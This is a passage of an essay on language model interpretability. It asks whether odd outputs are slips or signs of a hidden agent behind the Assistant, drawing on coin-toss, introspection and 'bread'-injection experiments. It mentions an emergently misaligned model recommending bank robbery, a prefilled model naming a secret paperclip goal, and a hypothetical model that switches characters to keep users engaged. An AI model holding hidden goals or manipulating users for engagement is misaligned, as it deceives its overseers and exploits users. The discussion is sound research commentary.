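Models can correct an answer after writing it. Marks and colleagues describe a case in which Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked whether 3 + 5 = 8. The model concluded in its preliminary reasoning that the equation was correct, but began its reply by calling it incorrect, then apologised and reversed itself. The researchers attribute the error to a strong bias towards answering no to simple arithmetic questions. The error closely resembles a slip of the tongue, since the model had reached the right answer just before giving the wrong one, and it doesn't suggest a hidden belief about arithmetic.

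The best evidence for something like a wish comes from a coin-toss experiment. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message from a user who was tossing a coin to choose between two requests. Heads meant a calculation about dice, and tails meant help with poisoning a city's water. The message stopped just before the result. The model continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The pattern held across many versions, while the base model usually gave the two outcomes about equal chances.

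In the coin toss, a preference influences a statement that should have nothing to do with it, as Freud thought had happened with the Austrian president. But the preference appeared after post-training, and the model doesn't normally hide it. Freud expected something beneath the polite surface to break through, whereas here the polite surface itself affects text written in someone else's voice.

Models have some ability to report on their internal states, but their reports are a poor basis for explaining an error. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) found that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 could detect and name an injected concept about 20% of the time under the best conditions. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues) found no false alarms when nothing was injected, and that detection was strongest when models were acting as assistants.

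Detecting that something is unusual is easier than identifying it. When one of the models in Lederman and Mahowald's experiment named the wrong concept, it guessed "apple" 74.8% of the time. They compare this to a well-known theory that people can notice something has happened in their minds and then invent an explanation for it. If a user asks a model why it wrote something hostile, its answer may be fluent but no more reliable than those guesses.

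A slip of the tongue also requires an intention to say something else. Lindsey tested for a rough equivalent by inserting the word "bread" into a model's reply where it made no sense. When asked, the model called the word an accident. But when he also inserted the pattern for bread into the model's activity just before the word, the model accepted the word as intentional and defended it. Its answer depended partly on what it had been preparing to write, not just on whether the word fitted the conversation. Lindsey stresses that such abilities are highly unreliable.

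This lets us ask whether an off-policy output is a slip, because what developers wanted may not be what the model was preparing to write. When a model trained on insecure code recommends robbing a bank, it may be writing what its internal activity was preparing, in which case the answer is off-policy but not a slip. The reply about 3 + 5 is a better candidate for a slip because it contradicts the model's own reasoning.

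### Is anyone behind the Assistant?

People who think rare outputs reveal something beneath a model's trained behavior often picture the model as a shoggoth, a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's stories, wearing a friendly mask. On this view, the model has its own aims and plays the Assistant to further them. On the opposing view, the model only generates likely text, and any goals belong to the characters in that text rather than to a hidden speaker. Marks and colleagues compare such a model to an operating system running a program.

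The disagreement matters in practice because, as *Are we aligning the model or just its mask* points out, training the Assistant to behave well may be most of what developers need if nothing is behind it, but won't be enough if something else controls it.

Hidden knowledge and emergent misalignment give the first view some support because they show that ordinary conversations can reveal very little of what a model can produce. The coin toss also shows that preferences can affect text outside the Assistant's replies. But a model can have unused abilities without those abilities amounting to an agent. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes the view that post-training assembles the Assistant from fragments of many speakers. On that view, an unexpected output could come from one of those fragments even if no single speaker had been there all along.

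What models write when nobody addresses the Assistant supports the second view. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual conversation formatting, and the model continued the text as if the request were part of a computer file. If there were another agent behind the Assistant, we might expect signs of it here, but the model usually behaves like a base model continuing a document.

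Some positions fall between leak and noise. Marks and colleagues suggest that training could produce a simple mechanism for choosing among characters. If developers rewarded a model for keeping users engaged, it might learn to switch characters whenever a user lost interest. The system as a whole would then pursue engagement even if none of the characters cared about it.

An apparent confession can't settle whether an output is a leak or noise. When Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a statement that it should not reveal its secret goal, the model said the goal was making paperclips. Marks and colleagues consider it extremely implausible that post-training gave Claude this goal. Making paperclips is the standard example of a dangerous goal in writing about AI, so the model probably completed the sentence with what a fictional AI would say.

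A large collection of out-of-character outputs would be more informative than a single one. If they come from a hidden agent, the same aims should appear in replies to unrelated prompts more often than the prompts can explain. If they come from a single distribution over possible texts, the aims should change to suit each text, such as making paperclips in a story about a secretive AI and robbing banks in a list of ways to get rich. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, ten million replies would provide about 100 cases to compare, but researchers would have to include the unremarkable cases as well as the striking ones.
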